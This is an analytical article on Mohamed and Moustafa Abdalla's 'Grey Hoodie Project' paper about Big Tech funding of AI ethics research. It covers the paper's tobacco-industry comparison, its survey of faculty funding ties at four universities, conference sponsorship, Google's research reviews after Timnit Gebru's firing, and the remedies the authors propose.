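# Mohamed Abdalla and the Grey Hoodie Project: Big Tech Funding of AI Ethics Research

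## The comparison with the tobacco industry (2020)

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, is a paper about who pays for university research on the ethics of artificial intelligence. Mohamed Abdalla was then a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Toronto, and his brother Moustafa was at Harvard Medical School. They posted the paper online in September 2020, and a revised version appeared at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, in May 2021. Governments ask academics for advice on regulating AI, and the brothers argue that many of these academics have a conflict of interest because they have also been paid by the companies that would be regulated. By conflict of interest they mean financial ties that could bias the academics' judgement, whether or not they do. They support this argument by comparing technology companies with cigarette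 companies, which spent hundreds of millions of dollars on academic research.

The Abdalla brothers begin with a thought experiment in which 10,000 health policy researchers meet to discuss topics including the harm that smoking does, and cigarette companies pay for much of the conference and many of the speakers. Few people in public health would now trust the advice that came out of such a meeting, and the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry's interests. The brothers write that technology companies sponsor the main machine learning conferences and that many in the field see no problem with this.

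Mohamed Abdalla's own doubts began in the summer of 2017, when he was an intern at Google. As Williams (2021) reported in *The paper has been very divisive*, an interview for the *New Statesman*, Abdalla felt that colleagues with right-leaning questions got little respect at company-wide meetings, and that executives passed the hardest questions to lawyers. He disagreed with the questioners' politics, but the process worried him, as did his colleagues' belief that they had a right, or even a duty, to make political decisions. He liked his team and did not think the company had a malicious plan.

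His doctoral work was in natural language processing. Most of his funding came from the Canadian government, and the rest from the Vector Institute (a Toronto AI institute that gets about a third of its money from industry), the university and its Centre for Ethics. He disclosed all this in the paper, along with the internship and that members of his immediate family had worked for Big Tech. Moustafa had nothing to declare. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech, Ethics-washing, and the Threat on Academic Integrity* (2020), Mohamed applied his argument to himself, saying "it's very difficult to assume that I myself have not been corrupted".

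The title refers to Project Whitecoat, a covert programme in which the cigarette company Philip Morris looked for European scientists with no earlier ties to the industry who might testify against limits on second-hand smoke. Abdalla explained that he changed the white coat to a grey hoodie because computer scientists don't wear white coats.

In the paper, "Big Tech" means 14 companies: Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Element AI, Facebook, Google, Huawei, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Samsung and Uber. Abdalla and Abdalla started from "large technology corporation", found that the phrase did not settle whether companies such as Disney or Yahoo counted, and put the list to discussion and a vote among people other than themselves. They left out Oracle, Cisco and Netflix, among others. They call the list conservative because, they argue, adding a company could only strengthen their conclusions.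 That is true for a count of professors who have taken company money, since a longer list can never lower the count, but a longer list would not help show whether the money changes anyone's research.

### What the cigarette companies did

In 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then a leading source of medical information for the American public, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton" on the studies that linked smoking to lung cancer. Demand for cigarettes fell, and the tobacco companies hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. In January 1954 they took out a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers with an estimated 43 million readers. They accepted "an interest in people's health as a basic responsibility" and promised to cooperate with those who protected public health.

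They also set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which they renamed the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. Its stated purpose was to fund independent scientists studying whether smoking caused disease. Respected researchers sat on its advisory board, and in 1986 the council reported that it had provided more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers.

According to Bero, in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, industry lawyers took direct charge of many of the council's funding decisions from 1966 onwards, and the council awarded at least $14.6 million to "special projects" between 1972 and 1991. In a 1978 memo, the general counsel of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote that the council had begun "as a public relations effort" and that the special projects served to find scientists who might act as industry witnesses. *Lawyer control of the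 tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), an earlier study of that company's papers by Bero and four colleagues, concluded that scientific merit "played little role" in the choice of outside projects.

Outsiders had little way of knowing this at the time. Whistle-blowers leaked the first documents in the mid-1990s, and by 1998 settlements of lawsuits by Minnesota and then by 46 states had forced the release of millions more. The settlement with the states also required the council to close, and a 2006 court ruling barred the American companies from re-creating it, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* recounts.

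### Four goals

Abdalla and Abdalla hold that an industry under attack funds universities for four purposes:

- to look socially responsible;
- to influence what universities do;
- to influence what individual scientists study;
- to find academics who will be useful to it.

For each they put tobacco cases next to technology cases, and the parallels vary a good deal in strength.

The two industries used academics in closely matching ways to improve their public image, at least in what outsiders can see. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi over the harm done by cigarettes, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools that the council had supported. When Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress in 2018, after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data, he promised that an independent group of academics would study the abuse of social media in elections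 and that Facebook would have no control over publication. In both cases a company in trouble offered its support for academics as proof of good conduct. Abdalla doubted that academics could be independent of a company that chose them and could stop paying them. This is a reasonable worry, but he had no evidence like the 1978 memo to support it. The evidence is slightly better for the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others founded in 2016 to work out good practice. The brothers cite an article in *The Intercept* that reported insiders' complaints that non-profits had no power there and that their names served a "legitimating function".

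The comparison is weaker for influence over universities. Imperial Tobacco withdrew its usual funding from an annual law conference at the University of Toronto after law students helped to bring charges against a pharmacy chain, Shoppers Drug Mart, for selling tobacco to a minor. The technology example involves no such punishment. Google executives who wanted to shift the debate on antitrust sponsored and planned a conference for policymakers, and invited a "token Google critic" to give it some balance. This is evidence of a deliberate plan, but it is more like the friendly symposia that cigarette companies paid for than the Toronto case. The brothers also remark that the Vector Institute, whose faculty included a Google vice-president and the heads of AI at Uber and Nvidia, had kept largely quiet about its funders' ethical problems. That silence is weak evidence because it has many possible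 causes. Vector was also partly funding Mohamed while he wrote the paper.

The tobacco evidence is strongest on how funding influenced the choice of research questions. The council's funders looked for projects that would blame lung cancer on something other than smoking, such as keeping pet birds, and steered other money towards the basic science of cancer. Bero gives figures for a sister body, the Center for Indoor Air Research, which three cigarette companies founded in 1988. A board of scientific advisers reviewed one set of its grants, and 70% of those projects studied indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Tobacco executives chose the other set, of which almost two-thirds dealt with second-hand smoke and most measured people's exposure rather than effects on their health.

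There is no equally specific evidence for technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla mention a $20 million programme on fairness in AI that Amazon sponsored jointly with the US National Science Foundation, but they cite no proposal that the programme rejected for its likely conclusions. They rely mostly on a survey of professors at four universities. Of the AI ethics faculty whose funding they could trace, 58% had taken grants or awards from Big Tech and 97% had some financial association with it. These figures show how many researchers a company might be able to influence, but not whether any research came out differently as a result.

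The tobacco industry searched for useful academics through Project Whitecoat and the wider effort around it. Bero quotes notes from a 1988 industry meeting in London, where the plan was to form teams of scientists in key countries, overseen by a coordinating scientist and American lawyers. The teams would review the literature or do new work "to keep the controversy alive". *The Grey Hoodie Project* compares this with the case of a George Mason University professor who, with indirect funding from Google, wrote research criticising antitrust scrutiny of the company. The professor then joined the Federal Trade Commission, which, according to the paper, later dropped its antitrust suit. Two months after posting the paper, Abdalla told the Future of Life Institute that he found this example "quite weak". Google might have funded the professor for views already held, or the money might have shaped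 those views, or neither, and he had no proof that the appointment affected the case. He was right to back away from the example. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, is a better one. According to *The Intercept*, he took advice on which AI ethicists his private foundation should fund. That is at least a search for academics, although by a foundation, and nobody has shown that its aim was to manufacture doubt.

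The George Mason story came from a report by the Campaign for Accountability, a non-profit, but Abdalla was more interested in Google's reply. Google objected that the group got much of its money from Oracle, another technology company. Abdalla said this objection only works if company money is a reason to distrust research, in which case it also applies to everything Google pays for. His charge of inconsistency seems fair. Google's reply is some evidence of what the company believes about funding, or finds convenient to say about it, but it is not evidence that Google's grants have biased anyone. The episode did affect the first version of the paper, in which the brothers explained that they were listing their own ties in full so that nobody could discredit them in the same way.

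### Influence without intent

Most of these cases involve somebody with a plan. The explanation that Abdalla gave at most length in the Future of Life Institute interview needs no plan at all. It goes roughly like this:

1. Young researchers have to show that they can bring in money if they want a job, and professors have to bring in more if they want tenure.
2. Technology companies offer grants, awards and fellowships, and so become what Abdalla calls a "pseudo granting body" next to the public funders.
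3. The people who pick the winners are fairly senior. Those who rise in a company and stay there tend to share its outlook, which in Silicon Valley includes trust in the market and in meritocracy, and a belief that social problems have technical solutions.
4. They sincerely judge that proposals built on other assumptions are less promising, and they fund fewer of them.
5. Researchers see what wins and adjust their questions, or the assumptions behind them, to match. The next round of proposals suits the funders better, and the cycle continues.

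Exposure adds to the effect, since a student who spends a fellowship or an internship inside a company may absorb its view of ethics before forming their own. Abdalla counts things like a Microsoft scholarship as a measure of exposure, though he does not think one steers a professor's research question 20 years later. Caution also plays a part, because conference organisers who get half their budget from one industry will hesitate to offend it, even if no sponsor makes a threat. Abdalla thinks refusing the money would not help much. Scrupulous researchers who turned it down would lose jobs and promotions to those who accepted, and their views would disappear from the field. The effect also reaches policymakers. If academics lean towards industry, a busy policymaker who listens to industry, academics and the public hears the same view from two of the three.

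Nobody disputes that academics need grants or that companies give them. But Abdalla and Abdalla had no data on whether company reviewers mark down work that challenges their assumptions, or whether applicants adjust their questions to suit the company. The theory is also rather hard to refute as it stands. Abdalla accepts that companies fund some of their critics and explains this as a way to appear balanced, so grants to supporters and grants to critics both fit the theory. Testing it would require finding out whether critics win grants less often than other applicants of similar quality.

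The comparison is also awkward because the internal documents that make the tobacco history so damning prove intent. They do not support an account in which everyone means well. Evidence that funded research differs from unfunded research would support such an account, regardless of what anyone intended.

### Comparing funded and unfunded work

That evidence exists for tobacco. Bero describes a study that she and Deborah Barnes published in 1998, covering 106 review articles on the health effects of second-hand smoke. They scored the quality of each article's methods and recorded its publication date, the illnesses it covered, whether it was peer reviewed, and whether it had a tie to the tobacco industry. They then used logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed, to see what predicted the conclusion that second-hand smoke is not harmful.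 The quality score did not predict it (p = 0.83). The only factor that did was an industry tie, which multiplied the odds of that conclusion by 88.4 (95% confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5). The interval is very wide, but even its lower end is a very large effect.

This design cannot show whether the money or the opinion came first. The companies sought out scientists who already had doubts, so some of these authors may have believed what they wrote before anyone paid them. This may not matter much to a government that relies on the literature, because an industry can bias the literature by promoting some scientists' views as well as by changing minds.

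Another piece of tobacco evidence is less solid than Abdalla and Abdalla suggest. They write that tobacco-sponsored events were "skewed and of poorer quality" compared with other events, and cite two studies that Bero co-wrote and summarises. In one, 46% of articles from symposia on second-hand smoke agreed with the industry's position, against 20% of a random sample of journal articles. But the industry had sponsored only six of the 11 symposia, so the study compares symposia with journals rather than sponsored events with other events. In the other, peer-reviewed journal articles had better methods than symposium articles, regardless of who had funded them. Bero thinks that sponsored research is not consistently worse in its methods, and that bias can enter through how the question is framed, how the study is conducted and whether it is published. If anything, this fits Abdalla's theory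 better than the claim about quality does, since the theory is mainly about research questions.

The brothers made no comparison of this kind for AI. Abdalla said that nobody could, "because there isn't an event that isn't sponsored by big tech". That may be true of events, but individual professors could be compared. Of the AI ethics faculty with traceable funding, 58% had taken direct grants and 42% had not, so somebody could read what the two groups wrote. The comparison group nearly disappears under the looser measure, by which 97% had some association. Deciding what to look for may be harder, because few papers on AI ethics reach a yes-or-no conclusion, as a review of whether second-hand smoke is harmful does. One could record, for example, whether a paper recommends binding regulation or treats fairness as a purely mathematical problem. Until someone does, the case that funding shapes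 AI ethics rests on analogy, and its strength depends on how alike the two industries are.

### The limits of the analogy

In the first version of the paper, Abdalla and Abdalla conceded that the two industries affect society differently and that people largely regard Big Tech as a net benefit. They say they are not questioning any individual's integrity, and that well-intentioned and skilled researchers do the vast majority of academic work. They also acknowledge that they compare only the public side of each history, because no litigation has opened the technology companies' files.

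It is hard to know how much weight to give that last admission. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, people in tobacco control came to see conflicts of interest as central only after researchers began to publish from the industry's documents in 1995. A critic of the tobacco council in 1985 would have been right with little more evidence than the Abdallas had in 2020. But companies with nothing to hide would also be expected to give research grants and make statements about responsibility. Technology companies also have ordinary reasons to pay computer scientists, whereas cigarette companies had no comparable use for research on lung cancer. Abdalla told the Future of Life Institute that a better optimisation algorithm improves a technology company's products and that a graduate student on a company fellowship is easier to hire.

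The brothers chose tobacco partly because historians and health researchers have studied it so thoroughly. They also say openly that they wanted to "leverage the negative gut reaction" that readers have to tobacco money. While they were workshopping the paper, well-meaning academics could not see how funding might sway the direction of research, and the brothers found that readers engaged more critically once tobacco came up. This is an understandable way to get a hearing, but distaste for cigarettes is not evidence about Google, and a reader who starts from it may accept the poor parallels along with the good ones. The drug industry might have made a fairer comparison. Its products do a great deal of good, yet the symposia it sponsors have, as Bero notes, produced unbalanced articles in favour of particular drugs.

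Some of the academics at those workshops believed that peer review was enough protection. The brothers reply that medicine and public health also have peer review, and the tobacco data support their argument. Among the 106 reviews of second-hand smoke, peer review made no detectable difference to the conclusion (odds ratio 1.3, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.4). Several medical journals now refuse tobacco-funded work instead of relying on their reviewers to guard against the influence of funding. *Tobacco in Australia*, a reference work, lists *PLOS Medicine* (since 2010) and the *BMJ* (since 2013) among them. The comparison of journal and symposium articles suggests that peer review does improve methods. But reviewers can only judge the papers that reach them, and if Abdalla is right about how the influence works, much of the damage is in the questions that researchers dropped before they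 wrote anything.

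## The survey of professors, journals and conferences (2020)

The figures of 58% and 97% come from professors' own CVs and websites. Abdalla and Abdalla studied the computer science departments of two public research universities, Toronto and Berkeley, and two private ones, MIT and Stanford. From each department's online list, they selected the tenured and tenure-track research professors, excluding emeritus professors, for a total of 267 people.

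They identified AI faculty by the interests listed on the department's page, and counted as AI ethics faculty anyone who had published at least one paper on AI's ethics or societal impact between January 2015 and April 2020. Then they checked whether each professor had ever won a grant or award from one of the 14 companies, whether one had paid for any of the professor's doctoral or postdoctoral years, and whether the professor had ever worked for one, including as an intern, consultant or visitor. They recorded each answer as yes, no or unknown, using unknown when the professor had put too little online to tell. "Direct funding" in the table means a yes on grants and awards, and "financial association" means a yes on any of the three questions. The percentages leave out the unknowns.

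| Professors | Direct funding (yes / no / unknown) | Yes, among known | Financial association (yes / no / unknown) | Yes, among known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (267) | 77 / 72 / 118 | 52% | 125 / 23 / 119 | 84% |
| AI (135) | 48 / 35 / 52 | 58% | 75 / 10 / 50 | 88% |
| AI ethics (49) | 19 / 14 / 16 | 58% | 32 / 1 / 16 | 97% |

AI ethics faculty were no more likely to have direct funding than AI faculty in general. The brothers point out that the percentage rises from 52% when they narrow the survey to ethics. They included the middle row, for AI faculty in general, because companies' interest in AI of any kind might explain the rise, and for direct funding it seems to explain all of it. This is some evidence against the idea that companies single out ethicists for grants. It is consistent with Abdalla's account of influence, which only requires that ethicists compete for the money like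 everyone else.

The gap in financial association is larger. Of the 115 professors without an ethics paper whose financial ties were known, 93 (81%) had an association, compared with 97% for the ethics faculty. A difference that big would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. But the way the brothers handled missing information creates a problem with the 97% figure.

### The unknowns

The brothers could not determine the direct funding status of 44% of all the professors and 16 of the 49 AI ethics faculty. The true share of AI ethics faculty with direct funding therefore lies between 39% (19 of 49), if none of the 16 had received any, and 71% (35 of 49), if all of them had. By the same calculation, between 65% and 98% of AI ethics faculty at these universities had some financial association with the companies.

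The bottom of the range for direct funding may be too low. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, compared the CVs of academic journal editors with public records of company funding. Published funding statements and companies' lists of award winners revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor (95% interval 5% to 25%). Journal editors are rather well connected, so the exact figure may not apply to the professors in the Abdallas' survey. Still, a professor who posts no CV could easily have company funding that outsiders can't see. The Abdallas also treated every CV as complete, so they counted anyone who left an award off their CV as not having received it.

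The figure for financial association is biased in the other direction. One known tie was enough for a yes, but a no required an answer to all three questions. Of MIT's nine AI ethics faculty, for example, two had direct funding, two did not, and five were unknown. For financial association, two were yeses and seven were unknown. The two professors without direct funding must have moved to unknown, presumably because their websites did not cover their student funding or earlier jobs. Professors without ties are therefore more likely to be left out of the calculation than those with ties, so the 97% would be too high even if professors left things off their websites at random.

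The tables also contain a copying mistake. In the breakdown of AI faculty's financial associations, the Stanford and Berkeley rows repeat the rows for AI ethics faculty, so the "yes" counts for the four schools add up to 61 rather than the stated 75. The stated total and the headline 88% are probably still right, because elsewhere the paper lists 29 AI professors at Stanford and 33 at Berkeley, and these 62 are exactly the number left when Toronto's and MIT's professors are subtracted from the total of 135. The list of funders has smaller errors, with the schools' figures adding up to 24 rather than 25 for Microsoft and 14 rather than 13 for IBM.

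### What counts as a tie

Google had funded 44 of the 77 professors who had received direct funding, Microsoft 25, Amazon 14, IBM and Facebook 13 each, and Nvidia 9. These counts cover whole careers and ignore the size of awards, so a small IBM award from the 1990s counts as much as a large Google grant from 2020.

The final version of "The Grey Hoodie Project" says that faculty "are looking to Big Tech for money", and Abdalla told the Future of Life Institute that at least half of computer science professors see the companies as a funding body. Both statements describe the present, but the data only show that a professor received company funding at some point. The share who relied on company money in 2020 was almost certainly smaller, but the data lack the dates and amounts needed to tell by how much. Abdalla also described the 52% as a share of all the professors, when it is a share of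 those with known funding. The brothers could confirm direct funding for 29% of everyone on the lists.

The category "AI ethics faculty" is also broad. Abdalla said he had defined it "very loosely", and one paper in five years was enough to qualify. It would include a roboticist who once helped with a paper on fairness, but it leaves out everyone who works on AI ethics in a philosophy department or a law school, some of whom also advise governments. The four universities are not typical either. They are among the most prestigious in the field, and companies probably try harder to build ties with them than with most. The share of professors with direct funding ranged from 40% at Berkeley to 61% at MIT (again among those whose funding is known), so these figures are a poor basis for estimating the share at other universities.

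Abdalla got "a lot of puzzled looks" for counting money that professors had received as students. He counted it, like past jobs and internships, as exposure to Silicon Valley's values, and argued that if 97% had been exposed, it was safe to assume that some of them had absorbed those values. That is plausible, but the survey didn't measure what they absorbed, and exposure can also put people off. Abdalla's own doubts began during an internship at Google, which the survey would count as exposure.

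### Commentaries in *Nature* and *Science*

To see who was shaping the discussion outside computer science, the brothers also searched *Nature* and *Science* for commentaries published after 2015 that matched "machine learning" together with "fairness", "bias", "ethics", "racist" or "disparity". They found 68. Removing pieces by the journals' own journalists left 51, of which they judged 17 to be about AI's effects on society. Ten of the 17 (59%) had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to one of the listed companies.

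The brothers describe the 17 as all the position papers "ever published" on the subject in the two journals, which is too strong a claim for five searches covering about five years. The searches would have missed a commentary that mentioned algorithms but never machine learning. The sample is also so small that reclassifying two articles would change the result by 12 percentage points. The brothers kept articles by company employees, so the ten may include work by people writing openly from inside a company as well as by academics who once did some consulting. The 59% looks low compared with the 84% of computer science professors with a financial association, perhaps because general science journals draw authors from other fields.

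Bak-Coleman and colleagues later did a much larger count in a neighbouring field, using 295 research articles on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They looked for authors who had been funded or employed by Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, or had collaborated with the companies' staff. They counted only ties recent enough to fall under the journal's disclosure rules, which cover three to five years. They found ties in 49% of the articles. This is close to the Abdallas' 59%, but partly by coincidence, since the Abdallas did not count collaboration and set no time limit. The newer study does show that company ties can be common in prominent research even when old ones, such as a scholarship from decades ago, are excluded.

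The share of articles with a tie depends heavily on counting every article that has at least one author with a tie. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had one, less than half the share of articles. Readers would have had trouble spotting these ties, because just 20% of the articles mentioned one, and 42% of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests had one. Among articles with an academic editor, 35% had an editor with a recent tie, and none of those ties appeared in the published article.

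Unlike the Abdallas, Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared research topics. Articles with company ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. This is roughly what one would expect if company money drew attention towards users' choices and away from the product. But it is a correlation, and researchers who already wanted to run experiments on sharing may have had more reason to approach the companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that they cannot definitively show that funding changed what anyone studied.

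### Conference sponsors and organisers

At NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, the brothers counted at least two Big Tech companies in the highest tier of sponsors every year from 2015, and more than five in recent years. The conference's own pages for 2017 and 2019 support this count. In 2017 the top tier at NIPS, as the conference was then called, included IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia. Google, Facebook, Amazon, Apple, Alibaba and Uber were all one level down, so counting only the top tier understated Big Tech's sponsorship. By 2019 the top tier included eight of the 14 companies: Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and OpenAI. It also included DeepMind and Waymo, which share a parent company with Google, and others such as Sony, Lyft and the investment firm Citadel.

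Because companies have technical reasons to support a technical conference, Abdalla put more weight on FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency that began in 2018. Google sponsored its first three meetings, and Microsoft and Facebook each sponsored two of them. VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship* (2021) also mentions the Ford and MacArthur foundations as funders. In March 2021 the organisers dropped Google as a sponsor of that year's meeting after it fired both leaders of its Ethical AI team, although DeepMind was also a sponsor.

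FAccT still takes corporate money. Its *Sponsorship Policy*, which two FAccT members reviewed in 2023, gives sponsors no say over papers, speakers or committees and requires them to pay into a general fund that they cannot direct. Two objections from the steering committee force a vote on a sponsor. The top sponsorship level costs $75,000 and includes a logo at the venue, thanks from the stage, up to eight free registrations and access to a list of attendees who have agreed to be on it. If the organisers follow these rules, sponsors cannot choose the programme, but the rules do less about Abdalla's other worry, that organisers will avoid upsetting a sponsor who has asked for nothing. They do require the chairs to share the budget with attendees, who can then see how much the conference depends on each source.

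The brothers looked up the past and present affiliations of the organisers of every NeurIPS workshop on ethics or fairness over five years. All but one workshop had at least one organiser who worked, or had recently worked, for Big Tech. They name the exception as "Robust AI in Financial Services" in 2018, whose organisers included the heads of AI at four big banks. They seem to have mixed up two workshops. The one with that title took place in December 2019, according to NeurIPS (2019), while the 2018 workshop on finance was Veloso, Kallus and colleagues' *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Financial Services*. Since the brothers report only one exception, either the other finance workshop had an organiser with ties to Big Tech or they missed it.

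The size of the teams matters more than the slip. The 2018 finance workshop had seven organisers. If one in five people in the field had a recent company job, and workshops picked organisers without regard to it, about 79% of seven-person teams would include at least one such person. Nearly every workshop could therefore have an organiser with company ties even if such people were a minority on most teams. Their presence is far from enough to show, as the brothers claim, that Big Tech controls the agenda of these workshops and, through it, the discussion. To support that claim, they would need to know how many organisers had ties, and whether workshops with more of them invited different speakers or accepted different papers.

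Their example of a workshop on "Responsible and Reproducible AI" with Facebook as its only sponsor also does little to support their argument. Facebook (2019) announced the workshop as one of its own contributions to the NeurIPS Expo, built around PyTorch, the machine learning software that Facebook developed. It is therefore unsurprising that Facebook was the only sponsor.

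## Reception after Timnit Gebru's firing, and the proposed remedies (2020–2021)

Abdalla and his brother posted the first version of the paper on 28 September 2020. *WIRED* covered it within two weeks, in an article by Will Knight called *Many Top AI Researchers Get Financial Backing From Big Tech*, and the University of Toronto's Centre for Ethics scheduled an online talk on it for 9 October. The *WIRED* article included some critics and a denial from Google, which Abdalla and Abdalla quote in their final version. In a November interview with the Future of Life Institute, Abdalla said he had tried to answer those critics as he spoke. He spent the most time on the objection that academics know who pays them and can criticise a funder anyway, so at least one of the critics had probably made it. He also said that no academic had yet criticised the paper to him, perhaps because of the pandemic.

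### Gebru and the "positive tone" documents

In early December Timnit Gebru left Google, where she and Margaret Mitchell led a team of 12 working on AI ethics. Gebru says Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish a paper, which argued that AI that mimics speech could disadvantage marginalised groups. Google said it had accepted and expedited her resignation. Jeff Dean, a senior vice-president, said her paper dwelt on possible harms and ignored the work under way to address them.

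VentureBeat covered the Abdallas' paper about a week later and discussed Gebru's firing, which Google employees had called retaliatory, immediately after the survey figures. Gebru had told VentureBeat that week that industry heavily influences AI conferences and that researchers need better sources of funding than companies and the military.

The paper was about to appear at Resistance AI, a NeurIPS workshop. The organisers wanted to explore how AI has shifted power towards governments and corporations and how to shift it back, so the audience was friendly. On a conference panel the same day, Rediet Abebe, a co-founder of Black in AI who was about to join Berkeley's faculty, said that she would refuse money from Google. She allowed that one person might keep their funding separate from their work, but said that if many people take money from the same source, the field as a whole will drift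 towards work that serves the funder. This is a better statement of the worry than most in the paper, because it holds even if the money hardly changes any one researcher.

On 23 December a second Google story broke. According to Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), which drew on internal documents and interviews, Google had that year started asking its researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before they took up certain subjects. Bias in Google's own services was one of them. Others included face analysis, the oil industry, China and systems that recommend content. Reuters described three papers that changed after company review:

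- A senior manager told the authors of a paper on recommendation systems, such as the one YouTube uses, to "take great care to strike a positive tone", though the manager added that they should not hide from the real challenges. The draft raised concerns about disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarisation. In the published version the authors wrote that such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content, and they removed all references to Google's products.
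- The authors of a paper on understanding foreign languages softened a reference to mistakes made by Google Translate.
- Another group had found that AI models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. After more than 100 emails with reviewers, they published the finding without their discussion of the legal risks.

Four staff researchers, including Mitchell, told Reuters they believed Google was starting to interfere with crucial studies of technology's harms. Google declined to comment. Dean had said earlier that month that Google researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year, and that the company was working to improve its review process.

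Reporters connected Gebru's firing to the Abdallas' paper. Quartz's *The dangers of letting Google lead AI research* called Google's week "a clear case study in the perils" of leaving so much research to large technology companies. Williams wrote that several of the concerns Abdalla had outlined in theory had since come true, and Abdalla agreed that his theoretical paper had become "a practical, applied paper".

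I don't think the Gebru case supports quite that much, since it concerns a company's own employee.

Google could order Gebru not to publish, but it has no such power over a professor with a Google grant, who doesn't send drafts to the company's lawyers. Her case also involved open control, whereas Abdalla's main theory is about influence that needs no orders. Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through the "sensitive topics" review.

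The documents are more useful to his argument than the firing. They show that Google cared enough about the content of research to have it changed, which makes it more plausible that the company would also care whom it funds. They also let readers compare a draft with the published paper, and nobody has comparable evidence for a grant. Williams mentions a third incident that is closer to the paper's subject because it involves people outside the company. A document leaked in October 2020 showed that Google planned to use "academic allies" against the European Commission's plans for the digital advertising market, although Williams does not say whether Google had funded these allies.

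The brothers added the "positive tone" story to their final version but made a small error. They write that public relations staff gave the instruction, but in Reuters' account the senior manager gave it.

### Reviewers, professors and Google

The paper appeared at AIES in May 2021, after another conference had rejected it. According to Williams, academics there dismissed it as "conspiratorial". That conference was presumably FAccT, because Abdalla told *The Register* that all of FAccT's reviewers had given the paper the lowest possible score (*Big Tech bankrolling AI ethics research and events seems very familiar*, 2021). At AIES, two of the three reviewers gave it the highest score and the third gave it the next highest.

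The scores show that experts disagreed sharply about the paper, but little more. The low scores do not prove that the brothers were right to criticise FAccT for taking company money, since a reviewer with no ties to industry could also have objected to the gap between their evidence and their claims. That gap was wider in the first version than in the last.

Few professors openly supported the paper. Abdalla said that apart from the brothers' supervisors, only Max Tegmark of MIT, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had told them directly that he agreed. Others had expressed agreement on social media, and Abdalla suspected that some were wary of speaking up on a sensitive topic. He also accepted that many researchers fundamentally disagreed with the thesis or refused to discuss it. Tegmark later recommended the paper to the journalist Sirota, who wrote in *Big Tech Is The New Big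 Tobacco* that the companies had "infiltrated" academic institutions. By then the brothers had added a statement that they were not claiming intent.

Frank Pasquale, a law professor at Brooklyn Law School, told *The Register* that the comparison was provocative but had some merit. Cigarette companies asked who really knew whether smoking caused cancer, and Pasquale said that many academics now talk the same way about the harms of YouTube and other platforms, to justify more funding and more study. But the academics may be right, because an honest researcher can be unsure what YouTube does to its users, whereas the cigarette companies professed doubt about something their own research had confirmed. Pasquale also wanted more funding from other sources, and access to company data for independent researchers. Without that access, a professor who refuses all company money may still need the company's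 help to study its platform.

Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft did not comment. Google said that it had given more than 6,500 research grants in 15 years, and that its programmes were open to applications and gave "unrestricted funding". This addresses whether the grants come with conditions, but not Abdalla's accusation, which is about who chooses the recipients and what applicants do to be chosen.

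### What the brothers revised

Abdalla and Abdalla first wrote that Big Tech "is actively distorting" academia to suit its needs, but changed this to "can actively distort" in the final version. They also cut the words "in a rigorous manner" from the abstract's promise to demonstrate the companies' influence. They added a statement that they do not claim the companies are intentionally trying to influence academia, because they cannot prove it.

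The tone changed elsewhere too. The original reference to "group-think in the fairness field" became one to a concentration of influence in AI ethics. Advice that academics view corporate initiatives "with cynicism" became advice to learn from other fields. The acknowledgements thank reviewers from AIES and the Resistance AI workshop, and people who offered constructive criticism on Twitter.

These changes improved the paper, but the brothers did not make them consistently. The final abstract still describes research funding as "a tool used by Big Tech" to improve its image, sway universities and find receptive academics. It is hard to see how a company could use a tool for those purposes without intending to.

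### Disclosure and sequestration

The remedies in the final version start from a principle: people who claim to study the effects of a company's technology on society should be financially independent of the company. The brothers accept that a complete break between universities and industry may be impossible, and that some would think it undesirable. They consider company money more acceptable for technical research. While larger changes are under discussion, they ask for four things:

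- Every researcher should have to post their full funding history and past affiliations online.
- Universities should publish their position on whether companies may fund individual researchers, and consider alternatives such as sending the money only to departments or national funding bodies.
- The field should debate whether it ought to seek outside funding at all, and how to stop industry from co-opting its work.
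- Computer scientists should actively seek out people who disagree with them.

Abdalla explained some of the reasoning behind the remedies to the Future of Life Institute. He said a university that has to state a position publicly will also have to defend it, and he thought most universities had never seriously considered the risks. To find critics, he wanted departments to look beyond candidates who list AI ethics on their CVs and seek out people who would challenge the department's views.

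The brothers want the funding histories in the first item mainly as data. The biggest obstacle to their own survey was missing funding information, which is needed to measure how far industry money reaches. Abdalla thinks disclosure does very little to guard against bias, because telling people about a conflict of interest does not remove it. The brothers prefer sequestration, a term they take from a 2019 article by Daniel Goldberg in *Public Health Ethics*. It means eliminating the financial relationship, or at least severely cutting it back.

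In its most drastic proposal, "The Grey Hoodie Project" asks academics to consider separating AI ethics from computer science departments and giving the field a stricter code of ethics and operation. Abdalla compared this with bioethics, which has its own departments outside medicine and biology, though he admitted that he was no expert on its history. He said that nobody in a separate AI ethics department should be allowed any relationship with Big Tech companies.

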